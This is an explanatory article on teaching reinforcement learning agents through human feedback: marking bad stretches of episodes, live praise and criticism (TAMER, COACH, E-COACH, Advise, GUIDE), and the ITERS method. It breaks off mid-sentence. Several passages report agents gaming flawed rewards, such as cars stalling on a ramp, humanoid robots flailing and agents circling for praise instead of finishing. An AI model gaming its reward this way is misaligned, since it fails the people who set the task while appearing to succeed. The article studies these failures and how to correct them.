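# Marking bad behaviour in episodes and comparing trajectories as ways to teach a reinforcement learning agent

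## Rewards, episodes and the forms human feedback can take

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where a program learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. After each action the program receives a numerical score, and it gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play Go and Atari games, control robots and drive simulated cars. Usually an engineer writes the formula that produces the scores. Where no formula expresses what people want, a person can judge the program's behaviour instead, and an algorithm turns those judgements into scores.

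A person can give such judgements in two main ways. They can watch one run and point out what was good or bad in it, or compare two stretches of behaviour and say which is better. The second way has become so common that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from comparisons, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

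### A drive in ten steps

The *agent* is the program that learns. At each time step it observes a *state* (for example, a car's lane, its speed and the positions of the nearest vehicles) and picks an *action* (change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing). The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number for that step. The agent learns by changing its *policy*, the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

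An *episode* is one run of the agent from a start state to an end point, such as a single drive. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in an episode or part of one, and a *segment* is a continuous stretch of a trajectory. The *return* of a trajectory $\tau$ with $T$ steps is the sum of its rewards:

$$G(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so a point now counts for more than a point in an hour. With or without discounting, the agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. It will therefore take a step with a low reward if later rewards more than make up for it.

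Suppose a car drives for ten steps and earns +1 for each, with no discount, so its return is 10. It changes lane at steps 4, 5 and 7. The owner dislikes more than two lane changes in any five steps, and objects to this drive because steps 3 to 7 contain three, as do steps 4 to 8. On a second drive, the car stays in its lane and also earns 10. The owner finds the second drive clearly better, but because the returns are equal, nothing in the training pushes the agent towards that kind of driving over the first.

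The example simplifies an experiment by Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*. Their simulated car drove on a four-lane highway and was rewarded for avoiding collisions and keeping a safe speed, but the reward had no term for lane changes. The "owner" was a *simulated annotator*, a program that labels behaviour by a known rule in place of a person.

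### Why written rewards go wrong

The car has a *misspecified reward*: a reward function whose maximisation produces behaviour its designer does not want. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. Let $r$ be the reward that would capture what the person really wants, which nobody can observe, and $\hat{r}$ the reward somebody actually wrote. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ as measured by $r$, and let a star denote a best policy for the reward in the subscript. Then $\hat{r}$ is misspecified if

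$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat{r}}) < J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

This means that the agent that does best under the written reward does worse, by the person's own standards, than an agent could have done. The definition depends only on the best policies, so a reward can have the wrong value at almost every step and still be acceptable if maximising it produces the right behaviour. In the car example, many policies tie for best under the written reward, some smooth and some weaving, and training may produce either kind.

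In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort the errors into three kinds and illustrate them with traffic. A designer may include the right quantities but weight them badly, for instance by penalising hard acceleration too little. The designer may also measure the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. Finally, the measurement may cover too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways can push congestion into side streets.

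Pan and colleagues trained an agent to control some of the cars merging onto a highway. The goal was to shorten commutes, but the reward was the mean velocity of all the traffic. Small neural networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that the far more numerous highway cars never had to brake. This raised mean velocity, but it also raised mean commute time because the cars on the ramp were stuck there. The study included nine flawed rewards in all. In five of them, training on the flawed reward lowered performance on the true one, and in four of those five the drop came abruptly as the agent grew more capable. One of those four rewards penalised lane changes too little.

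A penalty on lane changes, the obvious fix for the owner's car, would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian or driver who is behaving unpredictably, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The owner objects only to three lane changes in quick succession, and a hastily written penalty will not reflect that.

Specialists make much worse mistakes than this. Knox and colleagues calculated the return that published reward functions for self-driving give to two imagined trajectories, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They could do this for nine papers, and in seven the crash had the higher return. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, then repeatedly trained an agent, watched it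 and adjusted the weights.

Tuning reward weights by hand is hard even for professionals, and even when the terms of the reward have already been chosen. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a craft must land between two flags. Five of them worked without help and adjusted the weights about 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final rewards hit the landing pad in 20% of attempts, with a standard error as large as the mean, which is the result you would get if one reward produced perfect landings and the other four produced none. The other six practitioners also saw a running score of how well their reward agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of landings, and their agents reached 63%. The groups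 were too small for the exact figures to mean much.

Language models now write reward code too, and their rewards often beat human-written ones on benchmarks, but agents still sometimes collect high reward while failing the task. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports that this happened with 10.4% of the rewards from *Eureka* and 4.7% of those from *URDP*, two systems that use language models to write rewards, on 20 tasks for a simulated robot hand.

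The benchmarks' built-in rewards can also be faulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes humanoid robots that scored well at walking and crawling by flailing. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped facing backwards scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

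### Recognising what nobody ruled out

Anyone watching the backwards hop can see that it isn't walking, even though no designer planned for it. The learning algorithm searches among the behaviours that would score well. A designer has to anticipate all of them, including those nobody has thought of, while a viewer only has to judge the ones the algorithm finds.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name two ways people's foresight fails. People misjudge how small rewards add up, as when an agent in a racing task circles through the same checkpoints forever because they earn more points than finishing. People also mispredict which actions will earn the most reward, for example when an agent finds a bug in the simulator. Either behaviour is easy to spot on video. Gajcin and colleagues make the same case for driving, where a full reward function is very hard to write but a car speeding past acceptable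 limits is obviously misbehaving. The viewer doesn't need to be able to do the task, either. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the annotator to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but still gives useful feedback.

However, some things are hard to see on video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the authors rated recordings for whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark score for robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button (0.78), but only weakly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). Contact force is not visible on screen, and forward speed is hard to judge when the gait is ungainly. Part of the humanoid gap may come from the benchmark itself, given the behaviour its walking reward allows. The care tasks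 are more worrying, because a viewer could watch the robot scratch the arm without noticing the 3,000 newtons of force.

### Four ways in which feedback differs

Metz and colleagues classify human feedback along nine dimensions. Four of these matter most when choosing between marking episodes and comparing trajectories.

A judgement can be absolute or relative. Absolute judgements, such as "that was bad" or "six out of ten", concern one piece of behaviour on its own and are usually called *evaluative feedback*. A *mark* is a more specific kind of absolute judgement, in which the *annotator* (the person who judges) points to a moment or segment within one episode and calls it good or bad. In a *pairwise comparison*, which is relative, the annotator says which of two segments or trajectories is better, without saying whether either is good. The car's owner could mark steps 3 to 7 of the first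 drive as bad, or could watch both drives and choose the second. Only the mark shows where the fault is, but in a comparison each drive gives the owner something to judge the other against. Absolute judgements require the annotator to keep a standard in mind and apply it consistently, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) counts as a disadvantage. Comparisons require two segments or trajectories that are similar enough to compare.

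Annotators can also give feedback live or from a recording. In live teaching, the annotator, also called the trainer, watches the agent act and reacts immediately, typically by pressing a button. Other annotators watch recordings afterwards, often as *clips*, which are segments shown as video. Live trainers usually decide when to react, so their silence may carry meaning, an issue that does not arise when annotators answer queries.

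A method is interactive when annotators supply labels while the agent is still learning, whether or not they watch it live. Many comparison methods work this way: the agent trains for a while, people compare clips of its recent behaviour, and it trains again. Zhang and colleagues list five recent systems that learn from evaluative feedback and six that learn from preferences, and all eleven need a person to be available during training. Kaufmann and colleagues place learning from human feedback within interactive reinforcement learning, though they add that the agent should not have to stop and wait for an answer. Marking can also be interactive without being live. ITERS, the method of Gajcin and colleagues, trains the agent for 10,000 or 20,000 steps at a time and then presents recordings of its best episodes for marking. The alternative is to collect every label before training starts,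 but those labels won't cover the new ways to misbehave that the agent will find as it changes.

A person can judge a single step, a segment or a whole episode. A single step is too short for the car's owner, because each lane change is acceptable on its own and the fault exists only across several steps. Gajcin and colleagues similarly argue for judging several steps together, because a small change of speed means little but a steady build-up can be dangerous. With longer stretches, it is harder to work out which steps a judgement is about, a problem called *credit assignment*. If the owner calls the whole first drive bad, the trouble could lie in any of its ten steps. Shorter stretches make learning easier but labelling more tedious. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one compromise, which is to ask about single steps in batches from the same episode so that the annotator sees the context.

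Finally, the learned signal can replace the existing reward or be an addition to it. In both cases the algorithm commonly trains a *reward model*, a network that learns from human labels to predict how good behaviour is and whose output serves as reward. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues concentrates on methods in which human feedback is the only source of information about the goal. The alternative is *reward shaping*: adding a further signal to an existing reward in order to steer learning. ITERS does this with marks. It would be natural to assume that marks go with adding and comparisons with replacing, but the two choices are independent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use comparisons to learn a correction $g$, which they add to the reward somebody wrote by hand:

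$$\hat{r}_{\text{new}} = \hat{r}_{\text{written}} + g$$

They reason that a written reward may be right nearly everywhere, in which case fixing a few transitions is enough and people don't have to teach the whole task through their choices.

The word "shaping" can mislead here because it has an older, stricter meaning. In the research on safe shaping that Knox and colleagues recommend, the goal is to speed up learning without changing which policies are best. A correction to a misspecified reward has to change which policies are best. For the owner's car, that means keeping the +1 per step and subtracting something for weaving.

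### From a difference in return to a probability

A mark can become a number directly, for instance −1 for "bad". A comparison yields only a winner, so an algorithm that learns from comparisons needs a link between returns and choices. The usual link is the *logistic function*:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma(x)$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At $x = 0$ it gives 0.5, at $x = 1$ about 0.73, and at $x = 3$ about 0.95. Changing the sign of $x$ gives one minus the original value, so $x = -3$ gives about 0.05. In comparison methods, $x$ is the return of one trajectory minus the return of the other, and $\sigma(x)$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first.

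The owner's two drives both score 10, so the difference is 0 and the predicted chance that the owner prefers the smooth drive is 0.5. If the owner picks the smooth drive every time, that is evidence that the reward is wrong. If a learned correction takes three points off the weaving drive, the difference becomes 10 − 7 = 3 and the predicted chance rises to 0.95. Taking off another three points would raise it only to 0.998, because the curve flattens as the difference grows.

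## Live praise and criticism while the agent acts

A live trainer typically has one button for praise and another for criticism, and a program records each press as a number, usually +1 or −1. The algorithm's designer must decide how to interpret this number. A press could be a reward for the last step, a forecast of where that step will lead, or a judgement of whether the agent is doing better than usual. Each interpretation needs a different learning rule, and a rule built for one can fail badly when the trainer means another.

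### One step, three possible scores

In a hypothetical example, a virtual dog has to cross a garden without trampling the flowers. It can walk straight through them for 0 points, take a long detour for 6, or follow the shortest path around them for 10. It receives the points on arrival and always finishes the route it starts. The dog now takes the first step of the detour.

If the trainer's signal is a reward, the right score for that step is 0, because the dog hasn't arrived and has earned nothing yet. If the signal is a long-run value, the right score is 6, the return the step leads to. The usual symbol for this value is $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$.

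The remaining reading depends on the dog's habits. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the agent might take in that state, weighted by how often it takes them. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than this average:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

For a dog that nearly always tramples the flowers, $V^\pi(s)$ is close to 0 and the detour has an advantage of about +6. The advantage is about −4 for a dog that nearly always takes the shortest path, and 0 for a dog that always takes the detour.

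### Collecting praise without finishing

Treating praise and criticism as reward lets any standard reinforcement learning algorithm use them unchanged. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe an early example, a controller that learned from rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 and counted silence as 0. They report that it learned useful behaviour from consistent feedback and worse behaviour from inconsistent feedback.

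People praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), added up the feedback of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, and found that praise outweighed criticism for 45 of them.

This habit causes trouble in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Suppose a trainer praises steps towards the goal and criticises steps away from it less consistently. An agent that walks back and forth then gains a little reward on every round trip. Without discounting, it can collect unlimited reward this way. Reaching the goal would stop the praise, so the best policy never reaches it, however much the trainer rewards arrival. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

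Discounting weakens the pull of the loop. If a loop earns an average of $c$ per step and the discount factor is $\gamma$, its return is roughly

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With $c = 0.5$, the loop is worth 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.5 at $\gamma = 0$. An agent one step from a goal worth 10 would therefore finish the task at $\gamma = 0.9$ but keep circling at $\gamma = 0.99$.

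To test the idea, Knox and Stone modelled the feedback that each of 19 people had given in the car task and used each model as the reward for a standard learning algorithm. The car had to rock between two slopes to gain enough speed to reach the top of one, and an episode ended after 400 steps if it had not. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), all 19 models led to the worst possible performance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. The agents drove well at first and then deteriorated, and the five undiscounted agents that the researchers watched all went round in circuits. Under every model, the predicted human reward per episode was higher at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, so the algorithm had succeeded in finding behaviour that scored higher than driving up the hill.

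The 19 people in this test had trained an agent that considered only immediate feedback, and they might have praised a more far-sighted agent differently. To address this weakness, Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in a grid world, where people trained agents under the discount factor being tested. They concluded from the two analyses that tasks of this kind need heavy discounting.

Other researchers had already been discounting heavily, apparently without noticing the pattern. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) found that earlier methods for learning from human reward mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas programmed rewards are rarely paired with a factor below 0.9. One method used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept about 13% of its weight.

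But an agent that ignores the future can learn only which action the trainer likes in each state, not what the actions are for, so it can't plan a new route when something blocks the old one. The 2015 article offers a partial remedy, which is to make the task a continuing one. When the agent reaches the goal, it starts again and later praise still counts, so it no longer loses that praise by finishing. This reduced and sometimes removed the problem, and it allowed the first successful far-sighted learning from human reward. The problem returned when the algorithm updated its estimates mainly for states near the agent instead of for every state. This is a serious limitation because an algorithm can update every state only in a small task.

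### TAMER: predicting the trainer's signal

TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement", sets the discount factor to 0. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. If so, the agent only needs to predict how the trainer would rate each available action and take the one with the highest predicted rating, without adding up future feedback.

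The prediction is a regression. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of numbers that describe a state and an action, and let $w$ be a list of weights. The predicted signal is

$$\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

When the trainer sends a signal $h$, the algorithm compares it with the prediction and moves the weights to reduce the error. People need time to react, however, so a fast agent may have taken several more steps before the signal arrives. TAMER therefore gives each recent step $i$ a credit $c_i$, the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step. It combines the recent steps into one weighted description and updates the weights with a learning rate $\alpha$:

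$$\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i\,\phi(s_i,a_i), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi$$

In the car task, a step lasted about 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the reaction time was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a press arrives exactly at the end of a step, that step began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for anyone to have reacted, so it gets no credit. The step before it covers the period from 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago. It overlaps the 0.4-second window of possible reaction times by 0.1 seconds, so it gets 25% of the credit. The two steps before that lie entirely inside the window and get 37.5% each.

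If the trainer presses nothing, the weights don't change, because the trainer may have looked away or left. In many tasks the agent needs no random exploration, because when the trainer keeps criticising an action, the agent's prediction for that action eventually drops below its prediction for another, and it tries the other action instead.

Live feedback gave TAMER agents a fast start, but not the best final performance. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and after two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The fastest comparable learner in Knox and Stone's table cleared 5 lines by then and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other methods did much better with far more practice, such as a genetic algorithm that cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. In the car task, agents taught by 19 trainers beat a well-tuned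 conventional learner for about five episodes before it caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others.

Reviewers have described TAMER both as learning a reward and as learning a value. Zhang and colleagues interpret the trainer's signal as the value of an action under the policy the trainer has in mind. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe TAMER as reward learning with a discount factor of 0. The agent chooses the same actions under both descriptions, because an action's value equals its immediate reward when the discount factor is 0.

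TAMER works best if trainers give an action the same score whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers are not quite this consistent and probably raise their standards as the agent improves. They chose a regression method that could follow gradual changes in scoring, but they did not test whether trainers' standards changed.

### The same step after different behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did test it by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog much like the one in the example above. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats, with 0 meaning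 "do nothing".

The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. Each participant trained one dog for three episodes, and the researchers had scripted all its movements. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as its label suggested, but in the third, every dog took the detour. All participants therefore judged the same first step in the last episode, and only the dog's earlier behaviour and reputation differed.

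| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Answers in the bad condition showed a statistically significant difference from those in the alright and good conditions, which did not differ reliably from each other. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 in all three conditions.

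These results suggest that the state and action alone don't determine the score. A regression that pooled the three groups would receive positive and negative targets for the same step and predict a value between them. The same conflict can arise while a single dog is being trained. A trainer may praise the detour on Monday because the dog has stopped trampling the flowers, then punish the same detour on Tuesday because the dog now knows a shorter way, and neither signal is a mistake.

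Treating feedback as the advantage explains why its sign changed between the bad and good conditions, but it doesn't fit the alright condition well. When the dog repeats its usual detour, the advantage is about 0, yet participants gave this step the harshest mean score of the three conditions. Perhaps participants who had already punished the detour twice lost patience with a dog that ignored them. The study gives stronger evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour than that it equals the advantage.

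### COACH: the trainer as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning rule, COACH ("convergent actor-critic by humans"), around the advantage reading. In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second model that estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected. The algorithm then makes good actions more probable and bad ones less probable. COACH drops the second model and uses the trainer's signal $f$ where the advantage would stand:

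$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment. Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes the action just taken more probable. Praise moves them in that direction, and criticism in the opposite one. With no feedback, $f = 0$ and the parameters don't change.

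Take a car that can change lane or stay, and let one parameter control its policy, so that the probability of a lane change is $\sigma(\theta)$, the logistic function. At $\theta = 0$ this probability is 0.5. The gradient for a lane change is $1 - \sigma(\theta) = 0.5$, and for staying it is $-\sigma(\theta) = -0.5$. Suppose the car changes lane, the trainer gives −1, and $\alpha = 1$. The parameter becomes

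$$\theta = 0 + 1 \times (-1) \times 0.5 = -0.5$$

and the probability of a lane change falls to $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$. If the car then stays in its lane and earns +1, $\theta$ falls to about −0.88 and the probability to 0.29.

A real trainer reacts 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so the live version of COACH links each signal to the action from $d$ steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace* $e$, a fading memory of recent gradients, which lets one signal affect a series of actions:

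$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the memory fades. In the drive from the previous section, the car changed lane at steps 4 and 5, stayed at step 6 and changed again at step 7. Start the trace at step 4 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0$, and let the trainer's −1 arrive for step 7. Going back from step 7, the trace adds up to

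$$0.5 - 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 \approx 0.44$$

The negative term comes from step 6, where the car stayed in its lane. The criticism counts against that choice too, so the probability of a lane change falls slightly less than it would without a trace, to about 0.39. A trace spreads the signal over time but doesn't show which of the recent actions the trainer disliked.

COACH is guaranteed to converge to a local optimum if the trainer's signal equals the advantage on average, because its update rule is then a standard policy gradient. The same holds if the signal equals $Q^\pi(s,a)$, since subtracting the same amount for every action doesn't change the average update. In practice, the trainer can't look inside the agent to compute either quantity and has to guess the agent's current policy by watching it.

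Interpreting feedback as an advantage also helps explain some habits of animal trainers. They praise a new trick less as the animal masters it, which matches an advantage that shrinks to 0 as the agent adopts the better action. They also praise a rough first attempt but criticise the same attempt once the animal can do better, as the dog study's participants did.

### Training a robot in two minutes

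MacGlashan and colleagues then compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers trained it with a game controller that sent +1, +4 or −1. The delay was six steps (about 0.2 seconds). The +1 and −1 signals used a trace with $\lambda = 0.95$, which halves in just under half a second. The +4 signal used $\lambda = 0.9999$, which takes almost four minutes to halve, so a single press could reinforce nearly everything the robot had done since training began.

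With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lure it to a cylinder, and then gave +4 for the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn from the lure or to travel back and forth between ball and cylinder, a task that combined two skills.

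The researchers traced much of this failure to forgetting and built a case that reliably showed it. They used many rapid presses, which added up to a large signal, to train the robot to stay still near the ball. They also trained it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once for this, it drove off. TAMER had treated the single +1 as a correction to a much higher prediction. For instance, if it had predicted 10 for staying and 5 for driving, repeated updates towards 1 would eventually put staying below driving. COACH doesn't have this problem, because any praise makes the praised action more probable.

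The experiment is persuasive about the forgetting but less so about which method is better overall. The only trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports, and the results show whether the robot learned each behaviour but not how well.

### When the trainer means something else

Trainers don't know how the algorithm's designer chose to interpret their feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, therefore analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward, the advantage, and a label that is 1 if the action matched the trainer's intended policy and 0 if it did not.

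COACH with traces can settle on a poor policy when the feedback is a reward or a right-or-wrong label, because its update ignores the task's discount factor. For example, suppose the agent can go right for an immediate 10 points or go left for 4 points now and 10 more afterwards. Going left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if it were 1. With advantage feedback, the original guarantee still applies.

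Their variant, E-COACH, keeps a trace that doesn't fade within an episode and multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

$$e \leftarrow e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t f e$$

Under reward feedback, every signal now applies to all the actions before it, so each action receives credit for the discounted rewards that followed, which is its long-run value. Under advantage feedback, the later signals average out to 0, leaving only the action's own advantage. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, but for a general policy it converges to a local optimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the policy is not the best.

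They also ran simulations in a 10-by-10 grid world with computed feedback. E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with right-or-wrong labels but had trouble with immediate rewards, because it always takes the action with the highest immediate score and cannot look ahead. It also had trouble with advantage feedback, though Shah and colleagues point out that it had handled such feedback well in earlier experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues. The weakness with immediate rewards may matter little in practice, because behavioural research suggests that people rarely give that kind of feedback.

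The convergence theorem doesn't rule out praise cycles, however. Its proof for right-or-wrong labels assumes that the agent can keep collecting 1s forever. In a task that ends at a goal, an agent could alternate between right and wrong steps, earning an average of 0.5 per step without finishing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives a discounted return of about 50, as in Knox and Stone's loop, while a direct path of ten right steps gives less than 10. E-COACH did not get stuck in such a cycle in the grid world.

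Human trainers also differ in style. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which some people mainly praised correct actions and ignored mistakes, others mainly punished, and some hardly responded at all. Experience with training pets affected their style, as did the instructions they received. In one study, telling trainers that the agent would take silence as approval, or as disapproval, changed what their silence meant, and the agents performed well only if they interpreted it accordingly. TAMER and COACH learn nothing from silence, so they miss this information.

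### Counting labels instead of adding scores

Another way to cope with unreliable trainers is to use feedback only as evidence about which action is right. *Policy Shaping* (2013) introduced a method of this kind, Advise, which treats each press as a direct label on the policy. Let $C$ be the probability that a label is correct, and let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is good is then

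$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If $C = 0.8$, one more "right" than "wrong" gives 0.8 and two more give 0.94. If $C = 0.5$, the labels are no better than coin flips and the result is always 0.5.

Advise multiplies this probability by the probability that the agent would choose the action from its own experience of the task reward, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the car would change lane with probability 0.6 and stay with probability 0.4. The trainer, with $C = 0.8$, has labelled lane changes "wrong" twice in this state and has never labelled staying. The products are $0.6 \times 0.059$ for changing and $0.4 \times 0.5$ for staying, so the car now changes lane with probability 0.15. Praise never enters the reward, so it can't build up into a return, which removes the incentive for a praise cycle. According to *Policy Shaping*, the method also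 copes well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback. However, it doesn't record how bad an action was, so a slightly clumsy lane change and a dangerous one both count as one "wrong".

### From camera images to a stand-in for the trainer

TAMER and COACH originally used hand-designed features. Deep TAMER (2018) replaced the linear regression with a neural network that learned from screen images. Poole and Lee report that it outscored human experts at the Atari game Bowling within 15 minutes of training. They also report that it worked well when reaction times were assumed to be uniformly distributed between 0.28 and 4 seconds, but did much worse when they were assumed to be mostly short.

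*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did the same for COACH in the video game Minecraft. Two of the researchers taught agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the walls of a room, using fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task. Patrolling shows what live feedback can add, because an agent that earns a programmed reward at each corner would learn to stay at one corner. Deep COACH learned to patrol, while Deep TAMER kept stopping along the way and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. Most of the feedback for walking to the block was negative, and the trainers gave less feedback as the agents improved. The strong preference for praise in Knox and Stone's data is therefore not universal, though two expert trainers are a small sample.

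All these agents stop learning from the trainer when the trainer stops pressing buttons, so a second source of reward is useful. According to Poole and Lee, Knox and Stone tried several ways to combine TAMER's predictions with a task reward. Using the predictions to influence which action the agent chose preserved TAMER's fast start better than adding them to the reward did.

GUIDE, a method from 2024, nevertheless adds the human signal to the reward. It is meant for tasks with a sparse reward, where the agent may act for a long time without earning anything. The trainer gives a continuous score from −1 to 1 while the agent acts, and the agent learns from the sum

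$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + f_t$$

The trainer's score $f_t$ guides the agent between the rare task rewards. Meanwhile, a regression model learns to predict $f_t$ from the agent's behaviour. When the trainer leaves, the prediction $\hat{f}_t$ replaces $f_t$ and training continues.

A continuous score avoids much of the uncertainty about silence, because the trainer is always expressing some opinion. But the agent is again maximising a sum that includes human praise, so a trainer whose scores are mostly above 0 could create a praise cycle, especially if the task reward is small. The stand-in model adds another risk. Poole and Lee observe of an earlier TAMER variant that people can often correct unintended behaviour while they are training the agent, but new kinds of misbehaviour may go uncorrected after they stop. The model also has to fit one function to scores given at different stages of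 the agent's progress, and the dog study suggests that those scores may not share a common standard. A later method, Pref-GUIDE, addresses this by turning the scores into comparisons.

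## Marking the bad part of a recorded episode

With a recording, the annotator has time to think. They can pause, rewind, mark exactly where a fault starts and ends, and explain why they marked it. The algorithm then doesn't have to infer which recent step a button press referred to. Gajcin and colleagues built ITERS ("iterative reward shaping") around marks of this kind, for cases where the written reward is wrong and conflicts with the user's judgement.

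### One round of ITERS

ITERS alternates between training and marking. The agent trains for a fixed number of steps, at first on the written reward alone. The program then runs the partly trained agent and shows the user the ten episodes with the highest return under the current reward. If that reward encourages bad behaviour, the behaviour should appear in these episodes. Low-scoring episodes are full of mistakes that more training would remove anyway.

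This selection works less well for other faults. If the reward neither rewards nor penalises weaving, a weaving car scores no higher than one that drives smoothly, so the weaving drives may not be among the top ten. If the reward wrongly penalises a good behaviour, the user will rarely see that behaviour.

The user marks the first and last step of a bad stretch and may add a reason. The reason can be a feature of the state, such as the car's speed, an action, such as steering, or a rule written like a database query, such as "more than five orders in a week". The program then makes 10,000 variants of the stretch, keeping whatever the user specified in the reason and randomising the rest. For example, if the car's owner marks steps 3 to 7 and gives the car's sideways position as the reason, each variant keeps those five positions, apart from a little random noise. The other features, such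 as speeds and the positions of nearby vehicles, get random values. A neural network can learn from these variants that the sideways movement is the fault, whatever else is happening on the road.

The network predicts how many times the user has marked a given kind of stretch. A new fault starts at 1, and a mark in a later round raises it to 2. The user therefore never has to say how bad a fault is. If the agent keeps repeating the fault, the user marks it again and the penalty grows. The program compares only the features named in the reason to decide whether two stretches show the same fault.

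In the next round, the agent loses points in proportion to the network's output $R_s$, which looks at the last $l$ steps. Gajcin and colleagues print a plus sign in front of this term but describe it as a penalty. With a minus sign, the formula matches their description:

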